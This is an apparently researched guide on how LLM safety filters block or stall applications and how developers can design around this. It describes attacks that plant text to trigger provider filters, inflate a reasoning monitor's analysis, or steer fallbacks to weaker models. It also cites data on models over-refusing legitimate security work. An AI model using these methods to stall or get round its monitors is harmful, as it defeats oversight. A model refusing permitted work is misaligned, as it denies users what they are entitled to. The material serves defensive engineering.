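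Sometimes there is no single turn to remove. The guide *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026) describes sessions in which the filter began blocking even the word "ok". The guide argues that the filter becomes more likely to act as security vocabulary builds up over a session, until an ordinary sentence triggers it. It also cites a case in which one command was enough, because it printed a 17,000-line blocklist into the session.

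The author sells a monthly digest about such problems and is inferring the filter's behaviour from users' bug reports, but the explanation is plausible for a filter that scores the whole context. A similar explanation appears in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, where a user was building a work scheduler for an assembly line. A reply on behalf of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, attributes some blocks on harmless messages to the full chat and codebase. If accumulated text causes the block, removing the latest document may not be enough, and clearing the history is more reliable.

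A second, less capable model can keep the conversation going, but the block still has a lasting effect. When Claude's apps hand a blocked request from a Fable model to an Opus model, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that Fable may hand over again after the switch if the original request is still in the conversation. If a developer has set up Anthropic's automatic fallback on the API, Anthropic sends requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered for about an hour after a fallback, to avoid paying for an attempt that would predictably fail.

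### Text that a new session reads again

Starting a new conversation clears a block only if the flagged text isn't stored somewhere the application will read again. Frichette calls a block that persists through stored text "sticky" and warns that one stored entry can break every later request until an operator steps in. The Wikipedia agent kept failing in this way after its operator told it to avoid the site.

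Flagged text can persist in a code repository because repositories are designed to preserve old versions. The bug report *HERMES.md in commit messages causes requests to route to extra usage billing* (2026) describes how the name in a commit message triggered the Hermes billing bug even if no file had that name. Because Claude Code put recent commits in its system prompt, a new session could begin with the name already in the context.

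The user who filed the report was paying $200 a month for a subscription and was charged another $200.98. When the extra credit ran out, several projects became unusable, although the dashboard showed that at least 86% of the weekly allowance remained. The user saw only an error about the lack of extra usage. Text that triggers a safety filter would persist in a commit message in the same way. Deleting a file wouldn't remove it. Someone would have to rewrite the repository's history, which disrupts everyone who has a copy, or add enough new commits that Claude Code no longer included the old one.

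Flagged text in a code file affects anyone whose agent opens the file. PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code failed when a developer named Theo asked it to analyse its own source code, and that another user's agents failed when they came across security-related content in a codebase. Starting a new session doesn't help, because the agent has to read the same file again to do its job.

Some assistants save notes from one session to use in later ones. If a note quotes the garage's invoice, the flagged passage may be in the context of a later session before the clerk types anything. If the whole claims department shares the notes, one clerk's session can disrupt everyone else's. Deleting the invoice won't fix this, because the note has its own copy of the passage.

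Retrieval systems also commonly split documents into passages and store copies in a search index, so a passage can stay there after someone deletes the document, until the operator updates the index. Stored copies of web pages delayed the effect of Aphyr's test string, and they would also delay the effect of removing a flagged passage.

### Retrying a request that can't succeed

Programs often retry failed requests because many faults are temporary. If a server is overloaded or a connection drops, the same request may succeed a few seconds later. Anthropic's Claude Code retries up to 10 times after such faults, waiting longer after each failure, a method called exponential backoff.

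When an input is blocked, retrying sends the same text to the same filter. Anthropic warns that resending a blocked request to the same model usually leads to another block. Another Claude model can usually answer, but Anthropic says the developer has to change the prompt if the request seems to ask for a model's internal reasoning. An error report in the Cursor thread *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations* marks a block as not retryable, but this helps only if the program reads that field.

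Claude Code treats blocked requests and blocked replies differently for companies that add their own policy check. If the check denies a request, Claude Code doesn't resend it to any model, because the problem is the request's content. Before version 2.1.239, it could resend such requests. When an output filter stops a reply at an early stage, Claude Code tries once more, which is reasonable because the model may write something different the second time.

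Engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. Large systems often put jobs in a message queue, and programs called workers take them one at a time. When a worker finishes a job, it sends a confirmation and the queue deletes the job. If the worker crashes first, no confirmation arrives and the queue makes the job available again, so a hardware fault doesn't lose any work. But some jobs crash every worker that takes them, perhaps because a file is malformed. Workers keep retrying such a job, known as a poison message, until it expires or reaches a limit on attempts. Amazon's and Microsoft's queue services can both move such jobs to a separate "dead-letter" queue after a set number of attempts.

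A limit on attempts works well for a single bad job. With a language model, many well-formed jobs can fail together because they share a flagged file. Suppose the insurer has 100 questions queued about one large accident, and each request includes the same police report. The report contains a flagged passage, and the program makes five retries after each failed call:

100 jobs × (1 first attempt + 5 retries) = 600 calls

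None of these calls gets an answer. Suppose each call contains 10,000 tokens and takes two seconds, and the program waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts. Each job then takes 43 seconds, with 12 seconds for its six calls and 31 seconds of waiting. One worker would need 4,300 seconds, or about 72 minutes, to finish all 100 jobs.

The queue may retry too. If it sends each failed job to the program six times, and the program makes six calls each time, the insurer makes 3,600 calls.

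| Retry settings | Calls | Input tokens sent | Time for one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 100 | 1 million | About 3 minutes |
| Five retries by the program | 600 | 6 million | About 72 minutes |
| Five retries by the program, six deliveries by the queue | 3,600 | 36 million | About 7 hours |

A harmless job queued behind these has to wait. More workers would shorten the delay but use up the insurer's rate limit faster, and other applications on the same account may depend on that limit. Under Anthropic's billing rules, the insurer would pay for all 6 million tokens in the second row if the blocks concerned biology, but for none of them if they concerned cybersecurity and came before any output.

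Whether the queue retries a job depends on how the provider reports the block. An HTTP 400 error from Azure may make the worker fail, so the queue offers the job again. Anthropic reports a block as a success, so a worker that doesn't check for blocks may mark the job as finished. The insurer then avoids the wasted calls but loses the answer without noticing.

Agents can also multiply retries by starting helper agents that read the same file. Anthropic warns that a single turn can therefore produce several blocks. It also notes that a fallback set up for the main agent doesn't cover calls that the agent's tools make to a model.

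### When the provider restricts the account

Providers also watch for customers who repeatedly send flagged requests. For models from GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

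OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses send a safety identifier with each request to reduce the chance that one user's misuse disrupts everyone else's access. The identifier is a stable code for one end user, made by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) a username or e-mail address.

| Policy | What leads to a restriction | Who can lose access | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
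| OpenAI, GPT-5 safety checks | Repeated high-risk requests, or one user's violation that OpenAI judges with high confidence | The organisation, or one safety identifier | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Suspicious activity above a threshold | The organisation, or one user if it sends identifiers | Restrictions are temporary; support can review them before a seven-day period ends |
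| Anthropic | Repeated violations of its usage policy | An account or an organisation | Appeal, or a request for review |

OpenAI currently applies the permanent identifier block to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, OpenAI restricts an individual user only after human review and warnings. It acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate security work.

Anthropic counts violations across a customer's entire API account when it decides whether to send a warning. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic invites customers to send hashed user IDs so that it can locate violations more precisely, but does not require them to.

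These identifiers show whose request contained the flagged text, not who wrote it. If the insurer sends an identifier for each clerk, the garage's invoice counts against whichever clerk opened it. If it uses the claimant's identity, a driver may be blamed for text the garage added. An unattended program has no obvious user. One identifier for the whole program would protect the insurer's other applications, but OpenAI could block that identifier permanently and stop the program. Without an identifier, the organisation itself risks being blocked.

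### Could planted text get someone banned?

This could happen under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, because enforcement depends partly on how often an account or user sends flagged requests, and neither company promises to ignore text that came from a stranger. Retries could make the problem worse. The insurer's one police report produced 600 requests, which a monitoring system might count separately. Neither company has said publicly whether it counts identical retries this way.

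One planted document would probably rarely be enough to get an account suspended. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean a user has broken a rule. OpenAI describes a warning as a chance to change course, not as a suspension. A human reviewer might also recognise that the same paragraph in hundreds of requests came from an uploaded file. Suspension is more likely if the developer ignores the warnings and the application keeps sending the passage for a week.

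There is no public case of someone losing access because of text planted to cause a ban. In the closest report, *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) described a 403 error that temporarily cut off a company's whole Azure OpenAI resource, the unit through which a customer uses the models. According to the error message, Microsoft had detected behaviour that might violate its content policy. Alvarez suspected that the application's own users, who were medical students, had uploaded study material with explicit terminology, and had expected the service to reject only the problematic request. The only reply in the thread was AI-generated, so the cause remains unconfirmed. But the error message shows that Microsoft can restrict a whole resource over suspected violations.

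Other reports give even less detail about the cause. gentic.news relayed a Reddit post in which an agricultural technology company said Anthropic had suspended about 110 users at once, along with the company's API account, without an explanation. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer who had been automatically generating instruction files for Claude guesses that the cause was prompts that looked like system instructions. Those prompts came from the developer's own project. Both reports show that a banned customer may learn little about the reason, which would make a ban caused by someone else's text hard to recognise.

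Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals for the first half of 2025. About 3% of appeals therefore succeeded, although the appeal and reversal counts may cover slightly different cases. These figures don't measure how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and the totals combine every kind of violation.

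An innocent customer could make a better case if it kept a record of which documents went into each request. Anthropic advises customers to store an ID with each API call so that they can find the content behind a violation. OpenAI asks anyone reporting repeated mistaken blocks for the request ID, the time and the exact safety message. With those records, the insurer could at least show that its clerks had typed ordinary questions and that every blocked request contained the same police report.

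## When the filter is stalled instead of triggered

A filter that is a reasoning model can also fail by taking too long to reach a verdict. It writes an analysis before giving its verdict, so anything in the context that makes the analysis much longer slows the application down. If the delay exceeds the application's timeout (the longest it will wait for a reply), the application gets no verdict.

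Suppose the insurer lets an agent pay small claims, and a reasoning filter has to approve each step. The agent opens a garage's invoice, looks up the policy and prepares the payment, and the filter rereads the invoice at each step. A single passage planted in the invoice could slow every remaining step, even if it contained nothing forbidden.

### More analysis to perform

A reasoning filter's speed depends heavily on how much text it generates. *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, describes a filter that can work with or without reasoning, and attributes the longer wait when reasoning is on to the extra tokens.

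Researchers had already slowed ordinary models with distractions, such as the difficult problems that *OverThink* (2025) hides in documents for a reasoning model to spend tokens solving. This hardly works on a filter, which is instructed only to judge safety and so inspects a puzzle instead of solving it. When Zhou and colleagues tried six earlier methods on a filter running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its analysis grew by at most 20%.

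Their own attack, published in June 2026, keeps the filter working on its task. Reasoning filters usually follow a set procedure of listing risks, assessing them and weighing the evidence. The filter treats the planted text as more analysis to perform and keeps going. In measurements inside one model, average uncertainty about the next token fell by half, from 0.264 to 0.132 bits, which suggests that the model was producing routine text and no longer reasoning usefully.

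The team prepared its texts on one open filter, TS-Guard-8B, and tested them on that filter and seven other models with three collections of agent tasks. The texts lengthened the analysis by a factor of 13 to 63, measured in characters. They transferred to the seven other models, lengthening the analysis up to 28 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 24 times on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

A higher ratio does not always mean more text. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio and generated about 77,000 characters. Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of only 26 but generated about 522,000, because its normal analysis is already about 20,000 characters long.

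### The README and the 59 minutes

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent in which the same model does the work and rates the risk of each action. Zhou and colleagues planted text in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model used about 84 reasoning tokens and 9.2 seconds per action without the planted text, which increased the reasoning 25.9-fold on average. The researchers report that this raised the filter's time on a single task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes.

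The 59 minutes looks like a calculation, not a timing. Fifteen actions at 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds, and

138 seconds × 25.9 = 3,574 seconds, or just under 60 minutes.

This assumes that time grows as fast as reasoning does. But 84 tokens shouldn't take nine seconds to write. Much of that time probably went to reading the context and writing the action itself, which would not grow 26-fold, so the real delay may have been much shorter. It is also unclear how many tasks the average covers. The paper describes 20 tasks, but its results table shows only three for each place where the team hid text.

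The planted text also made the filter overrate the risk of harmless actions. In the normal runs, the model rated no action high-risk. With the text in the README or a configuration file, it gave harmless actions medium and high ratings, which could block them. One passage can therefore both stall an agent and block its actions, and because the README stays in the repository, the passage can do the same to the next developer's agent.

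### Delays behind a shared filter

In systems made of several agents, one filter often checks the messages that pass between them. Zhou and colleagues built such systems with the LangGraph framework and gave them 25 tasks in five fields. In the worst case, a single check took 731 seconds (about 12 minutes), 148 times the normal duration.

Most checks were much less affected. Text planted in a tool's output made checks about 10 times longer on average, while text in the user's own instruction made them 1.6 times longer. The subject seemed to matter too. The filter wrote 12.3 times as many tokens on healthcare tasks and 1.3 times as many on legal tasks, but each field had so few tasks that the ranking could easily change.

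In one arrangement, a supervising agent and four workers shared a single filter that handled their messages one at a time. While the filter worked on a poisoned message, the other workers had to wait, a problem called head-of-line blocking. The system's throughput fell by 23%, and workers with harmless messages waited 113 to 146 seconds. The slowest check took 12 minutes, far longer than those waits, so it may come from a different run than the throughput figures.

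If the insurer used one filter for its whole claims department, a garage's invoice could hold up payments to customers who had never dealt with that garage.

### Ten shopping tasks

Zhou and colleagues also built a small online shop and gave a web agent ten tasks, such as finding a product, filling a cart and checking out. A filter called WebGuard rated each action before the agent took it. The agent completed only half the tasks on clean pages.

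| Condition | Tasks completed | Filter time per step | Filter tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 793 | 0 |
| Planted text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 31,203 | 5 |
| Planted text, 30-second timeout means "block" | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 5,644 | 34 |

With the filter set to block actions when it timed out, the time limit stopped 34 of the agent's 55 attempted actions, or 62%. Allowing timed-out actions lets an agent continue, but those actions go unchecked.

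Ten tasks are too few to show much about completion rates. If the planted text made no difference and the eight successes in the first and last rows fell at random among the 20 attempts, the last row would still have three or fewer successes about a third of the time. The 34 stopped actions are stronger evidence of disruption than the two lost tasks.

The delays are large enough to be convincing, but one task accounts for much of the total. That task, a checkout, used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for all ten tasks, and kept the filter busy for 22 minutes instead of about 10 seconds. The paper doesn't explain why the run without a time limit recorded five timeouts, or how steps could average 57.5 seconds under a 30-second limit.

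### Why a token limit moves the failure

A developer can limit how many tokens the filter may write, but a filter that reaches the limit before giving a verdict returns only an analysis. The application then faces the same choice as after a block, and an attacker who wanted to stop the agent may still succeed.

Time limits help more than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the attacker wins whichever way the defender sets the fallback. In the shopping test, the filter used 82% fewer tokens per task with the blocking timeout than with no time limit. A limit also shortens the wait for everyone else in the queue, because a stalled check would hold up a worker for perhaps 30 seconds instead of 12 minutes.

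Choosing a cap on the length of an analysis is hard. In the LangGraph tests, the longest analyses ran past 82,000 tokens before they reached the cap, which was far too high to keep the system usable. But a cap close to the normal length would cut off legitimate analyses of complicated claims.

Token limits can cause this failure without an attacker. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes a text-writing feature that occasionally returned nothing and raised no error. Lowering the model's reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped, so the developer suspected that hidden reasoning had used up the available tokens. A filter with the same fault would return no verdict, with no obvious reason why.

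Using a more capable model may not help either. Stronger reasoning filters loop for longer, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the filters following the planted text more faithfully. In the shopping experiment, however, the same text slowed a filter running on GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 and one running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9. DeepSeek-R1 probably writes more even without the planted text, so the same extra work would look smaller as a ratio.

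### Who pays, and who notices

Unlike an early block, which produces no output tokens, a stalled filter produces many. If filter output cost $10 per million tokens, 1,000 tasks at the shop's rates would cost about $8 normally and $312 with the planted text. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) distinguishes two harms: "denial of service", when no final answer arrives, and "denial of wallet", when the customer is billed for the excess.

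The insurer would pay that bill if it ran its own filter, but if the provider runs it, the provider may cover the cost. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August the company stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens used by the filter that approves the agent's actions, though a stall would still delay those users.

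A block usually leaves a code somewhere in the response, but a stall looks like a busy server. *OTora* describes a related attack that slows the agent itself while its answers stay correct, so a user would notice only the delay. A filter timeout can also be easy to miss. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes unfiltered with a success status. The only sign is an error message in the filter results, which a developer has to look for.

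The planted text is also less conspicuous. Unlike the weapons text in the Hades packages, the passages used by Zhou and colleagues read like ordinary safety analysis. A classifier trained to detect prompt injection gave them a probability below 0.001 of being injections, compared with 1.0 for familiar injection phrases. An operator who recorded the filter's token use would be more likely to notice the attack, because token use jumped from 793 to 31,203 per task.

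An attacker who only wants to stop an application will usually find it easier to trigger the filter than to stall it. The attackers behind GuardBreaker needed one comment containing a forbidden request. Stalling takes preparation, and Zhou and colleagues' first, unrefined texts barely lengthened the filter's analysis. Once they had a working design for coding agents, however, further versions cost about seven cents each.

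### Which filters are exposed

A filter can be stalled this way only if it can write at length before giving a verdict. Rules and ordinary classifiers take roughly the same amount of computation for any two texts of equal length. The filter described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes a single token, allow or block, with a target of finishing 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. But it rejects requests above a maximum length, about 2.1% of its traffic, without examining them, so an outsider might get a request rejected by supplying a very long document.

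ShieldAgent, a filter for agents that operate a desktop computer, has learned to stop after writing a short analysis. Zhou and colleagues increased its output 18-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point. Someone who can plant text but doesn't control the filter's server could not do that, so this result is weak evidence about the threat from a stranger's document.

Whether filters need to write so much is disputed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier matched a reasoning filter without generating any reasoning. It also found that the reasoning filter's verdict was fixed before it wrote its analysis, which would mean that much of the text an attacker can inflate does not make the filter more accurate.

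Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* supports keeping some reasoning in the filter. The filter it describes first answers with one token and reasons only about actions that this quick check flags. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the reasoning stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement comes from Anthropic instructing the quick check to err on the side of blocking. In a small test of 52 dangerous actions, the reasoning stage also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

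Claude Code's design limits stalling in another way. The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text in a README can affect the filter only by changing what the agent tries to do. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code as having the same integrated design as OpenHands, but Anthropic describes a separate filter.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks more exposed. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews Codex's actions and usually receives relevant tool outputs, which may contain a stranger's text. But it reviews only actions that would reach outside Codex's sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. In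 April the reviewer ran at low reasoning effort, which should also keep its analyses short.

If a review times out, Codex tells the main agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The action still doesn't run, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a practitioner's blog post.

Zhou and colleagues tested neither product, because they could not see the output of commercial agents' filters. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of their experiments or a direct reply. *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026), a paper on attacks that run up the bills of tool-using agents, cites their work. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (September 2026), a survey, still lists standard benchmarks for such attacks and reasoning limits that adapt to the request as open problems.

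## Building applications that survive a block

Developers can't control when a provider's filter will block a request, but they decide how many documents go into each request and what the program does when no answer comes back. For the insurer, preparing for a block starts before the program calls the model.

### Before the call

The program should assemble the context from separate parts and record who supplied each one. If it joins the instructions, documents and history into one long string and throws the parts away, it can't take out a single document later. Keeping the record takes a little storage and some programming time.

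Sending untrusted documents one at a time limits a block to one document, but the insurer then has to repeat its instructions in every call. Suppose the instructions take 3,000 tokens and an average document takes 1,000. Sending 4,000 documents separately takes 16 million input tokens, while sending them forty at a time takes 4.3 million. The difference in price can be much smaller, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). At that rate, separate calls would cost the insurer only about 30% more than calls of forty.

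If the insurer still needs large calls, perhaps because of a limit on requests per minute, it can group documents by sender. A flagged invoice from a garage then blocks only that garage's other documents. But many senders supply only one or two documents a day, so some calls will be nearly empty.

Removing known test strings takes almost no effort. Frichette recommends removing them from user input, retrieved documents and tool outputs before that text enters the prompt. Anthropic's string no longer works, so this protects against little today, but an operator with the code in place could quickly add any new word or string found to cause blocks. The program should replace the string with a marker, as Clawdbot did, and log where it came from.

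Developers can also label documents as data. Cohen advises putting a suspicious file inside a clearly marked section and telling the model that everything there is material to analyse. This helps against text that gives the model orders, such as an instruction to report malware as clean. Microsoft offers a stronger form called spotlighting, which converts each document to base64 (an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols) and has the model treat it as less trustworthy. Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default and warns that it adds tokens; base64 makes a text about a third longer. A developer who copied the idea on Claude might also cause blocks, because Anthropic's filters sometimes react to encoded data.

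### Why a label may not prevent a block

A developer can use a label to tell the model how to treat a document, but a separate filter that checks the whole context will still find a request for weapons instructions in the document. A filter that reasons about context could consider the label but can't rely on it, because someone who really wanted the instructions could write the same label.

The closest evidence comes from model refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of those without. The difference persisted even when users said the work was authorised.

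The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But its percentages imply that only about 125 of the conversations contained such words, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals occurred in conversations without them. Avoiding a few alarming words therefore wouldn't help much, and explaining the purpose doesn't seem to either.

Labels do help when the provider has built the filter to use them. On Bedrock, a developer can wrap part of a prompt in tags so that the guardrail checks only that part, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains. The insurer could tag the documents but not its own instructions, so the instructions would never cause a block. Leaving the documents untagged would also avoid blocks, but it would remove the check from the text that most needs it. AWS recommends a new random tag for each request, because someone who knew the tag could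 close it inside a document and put the rest of their text outside the check.

According to Microsoft, Azure's filter instead checks the latest user message for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, with an optional check for hidden instructions in text marked as a document. A flagged invoice in an earlier message might therefore not keep blocking a conversation on Azure, but developers should test this before relying on it.

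### Reading the reply

Providers report blocks in different fields, so the insurer needs one piece of code that classifies every reply as an answer, no verdict, or a technical fault. A list of known block codes won't be enough, because providers add new ones.

Defining success narrowly is safer. The program could accept a reply only if generation ended normally and the reply names one of the four queues in the required format. An empty string, Bedrock's preset apology and a refusal in the model's own words would all fail this test and count as no verdict. A good answer in an unexpected format would also fail, and a clerk would then have to read it.

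Anthropic's documentation describes the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but Bricken and colleagues write that they carry the same `refusal` stop reason as a block. The narrow test handles refusals and blocks either way, because it requires a queue name. An application that requests several alternative answers from Azure at once has to check each one, because Microsoft may filter one and return the others.

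A reply can look complete even when the model received only part of the document. ESET describes an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to push the malicious script past the amount of text a model could process. If the program shortens a document to fit the model's input limit, it should also record that it did so.

The database needs a separate value for "no verdict", stored with the reason code, the request ID and the list of documents in the call. If the field is left empty, the next program might assume that the model found no problems.

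After a block, the program should not resend the same input to the same model. A single retry some hours later makes sense only for an error code that has also appeared during an outage, as OpenAI's `invalid_prompt` did in July.

### Finding one document among forty

Suppose one document causes a block in a forty-document call. The program splits the documents into two groups of twenty and sends both. One group comes back with summaries, and the program splits the other again:

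40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

The search takes 12 calls, two at each of the six steps, or ten if the flagged document falls in the smaller part of an uneven split. Sending every document separately would take 40. The program can then quarantine the flagged document, storing it where no automated step will read it. By then, the other 39 already have summaries.

However, halving resubmits the flagged text five or six times, because one of the two calls at each step contains it. Sending the documents separately resubmits it only once. This matters because OpenAI can withdraw an organisation's access after repeated high-risk requests.

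The table compares the options for a day with 4,000 harmless documents, if the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them at random.

| Method | Calls | Blocked calls | Documents without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty per call, no recovery | 100 | 18 | About 727 |
| Forty per call, halving after a block | About 300 | About 115 | About 20 |
| One per call | 4,000 | About 20 | About 20 |

The program can reduce the number of blocks by sending only one half at first. If that half passes and a single document caused the original block, that document must be in the other half, which the program can split without sending it whole. This takes about eight calls on average, and the filter blocks two or three of them.

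Halving loses its advantage when a call contains several flagged documents. If they are spread evenly, finding four takes about 33 calls, and finding six takes about 43, more than the forty needed to send every document separately. A sensible program would switch to sending documents one at a time as soon as both halves fail. Sometimes both halves pass because the filter reacted only to the combination, in which case the insurer has all its summaries and no document to quarantine.

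Bedrock customers can search for documents that trigger a block without generating summaries. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a call that runs the customer's guardrail on any text without using a model. The call tests only that guardrail, so a document that passes might still trigger a filter run by the model's maker.

In a chat, the program removes the flagged turn and any stored copies of its text, then continues the conversation. Frichette recommends keeping histories short and quarantining sessions that repeatedly trigger blocks. Short histories limit how long a flagged passage can cause blocks, but the assistant also loses details the user may expect it to know.

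### When to hold an item

The quarantined document still has no verdict, and the insurer has to decide whether its claim can go ahead. A simple rule compares the expected loss with the cost of a review. Hold the item if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that an item with no verdict is harmful, L is the loss if the program lets it through, and c is the cost of reviewing it, including the delay for an honest customer. This assumes that the review always finds the harm. If a clerk catches only 80% of fraud, the left side becomes 0.8 × p × L.

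Suppose 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, each fraud costs the insurer $2,000, and a review costs $12. If blocks occur at random, the probability p that a blocked claim is fraudulent is also 0.5%, so the expected loss from paying it without a review is $10. The insurer would save an average of $2 per blocked claim by skipping the review.

An attacker can change that result by raising p, the share of blocked claims that are fraudulent. Of 10,000 claims, 50 are fraudulent, and the filter wrongly blocks about 50, nearly all of them honest. If one fraudster plants text that triggers the filter, p rises to 2.4% and the expected loss rises to $49 per blocked claim. If 20 fraudsters do the same, p rises to 29% and the expected loss rises to about $580.

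The insurer therefore has to estimate p from blocked claims that its clerks have investigated, because the fraud rate among all claims can be far below p. Even that estimate may be out of date if fraudsters have only just learned how the insurer handles blocks. It also helps to ask whether an outsider would gain from a missing output. Hardly anyone would gain from a missing summary of the canteen menu, but a fraudulent claimant would gain if the claim skipped a fraud check.

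A malware scanner should usually hold almost everything it could not assess, because the loss from letting an infected package through (L) is so large. If an infected package would cost a company $100,000 and a review costs $50, the scanner should hold any package with more than a 0.05% chance of being malicious.

In the online shop that Zhou and colleagues built, the agent completed more tasks when the system failed open than when it failed closed, but it also submitted a payment without review. It completed six of ten tasks when a timeout allowed the action, three when a timeout blocked it, and five on clean pages. In the fail-open run, 17 checks timed out, ten of them during the checkout with the unreviewed payment. A developer who compared only the number of completed tasks would have chosen to fail open. Zhou and colleagues also ran a LangGraph experiment, in which a filter that ran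 out of tokens passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

A developer could set a different timeout policy for each action. An agent could keep searching for products when the filter fails to respond, because little can go wrong, but wait for approval before paying. OpenAI similarly advises developers of agents that take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a policy.

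### When reviewers can't keep up

If an application holds every blocked item for review, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the insurer's clerk can check 48 documents a day and the filter wrongly flags about 20. If someone plants another 100 flagged documents every day, the backlog grows by 72 a day. An honest customer whose letter joins the queue after five days waits more than a week. ESET warns of a related tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay.

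The clerk can limit the damage by reviewing documents in order of p × L instead of order of arrival. The program can group documents that contain the same planted passage so that the clerk decides once for the whole group. The insurer can also limit how many held documents each sender may have and return the rest to the sender. An attacker could get around that limit by using many false identities, and a busy hospital might reach it with legitimate documents.

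### What to use instead of the blocked answer

Simpler methods can do some of the model's work. The insurer's claim form might already state whether a claim is for motor damage or injury, so a fixed rule could choose the queue without reading the garage's letter. The rule costs little to run and is unaffected by flagged text, but it can't write a summary or detect that a repair invoice doesn't match the accident. Frichette also suggests serving a stored answer, which suits a help page better than a new claim. For suspicious files, Cohen recommends static analysis (examining code without running it), a sandbox or human review.

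When one model blocks an input, another can often complete the whole task. In JFrog's test, several set-ups analysed the file that others blocked. The application can call a second model itself or use a fallback supplied by the provider. If the second model belongs to another company, the insurer may need a new contract before it can send customers' medical letters to that company.

A fallback also lets an attacker influence which model makes the decision. Someone who knows that blocked files go to a weaker model could add text to a file that blocks the stronger model, along with a false claim that the file is safe, meant for the weaker one. If the possible loss is high, a clean verdict from the fallback model should therefore not be enough to release the file. ESET recommends more generally that no model have sole authority to declare code safe.

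Programmers can easily leave the fallback out of less familiar parts of an application. Bricken and colleagues point to retry buttons, regenerated messages and continuations after a tool call, because each may build its own request. The fallback model also needs spare capacity. Anthropic warns that if its fallback model has reached its rate limit, the application receives the original block. An attacker who causes enough blocks could therefore use up the fallback model's rate limit.

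### Monitoring block rates by source

An alarm based on the insurer's total number of blocks would miss many attacks. If a garage sends ten documents and the filter blocks six, the day's total rises from about 20 to 26, which could easily be chance. The garage's own block rate, 60%, is much harder to explain by chance. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of documents at random, only about one in 70,000 senders of ten documents would have three or more blocked.

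However, the filter's mistakes aren't random. It often misjudges medical text, which could push a hospital over this threshold, so the insurer should compare each sender with others who send the same kind of document.

Anthropic's blocks arrive as successful responses, so the company recommends logging every block and every answer from a fallback model, and setting an alert based on the gap between the two counts. A growing gap means more blocked requests are going unanswered. Timeouts, model refusals and replies that Azure returned without filtering need separate counts.

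If the block rate rises for all senders at once, the cause is probably a change that affects them all, such as one to the provider's filter or the insurer's prompt template. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* recommends checking the pipeline by hand when many requests fail. Such a check could reveal a string that someone had added to the template.

### Tests before release

Developers no longer have Anthropic's test string, but they can build a small stand-in server that returns copies of each provider's block responses and test their applications against it. These tests send no flagged text to a provider.

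A Bedrock customer can also produce a real block by adding an invented word to the guardrail's list of forbidden words. The customer should do this only in a test account, because in the live system anyone who learned the word could use it to stop the application.

In one basic test, the developer blocks one document in a call that contains forty. The other 39 should still end up with summaries, and no later step should treat the blocked document as clean. The developer can also cut a reply off halfway, block the fallback model as well, or return a hundred blocks at once to see whether retries multiply. All of these tests should be repeated for overnight batches and retry buttons, which may run different code.

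The insurer also needs to test the real filter with ordinary documents. During testing, dw-eastwind found that Azure blocked the query about a gas detection tube. If the insurer sends 600 past repair invoices and the filter blocks none, the false-positive rate for such invoices is probably below 0.5%. That result is weak evidence about medical letters, which need their own sample, and it may no longer hold after the provider changes the filter.

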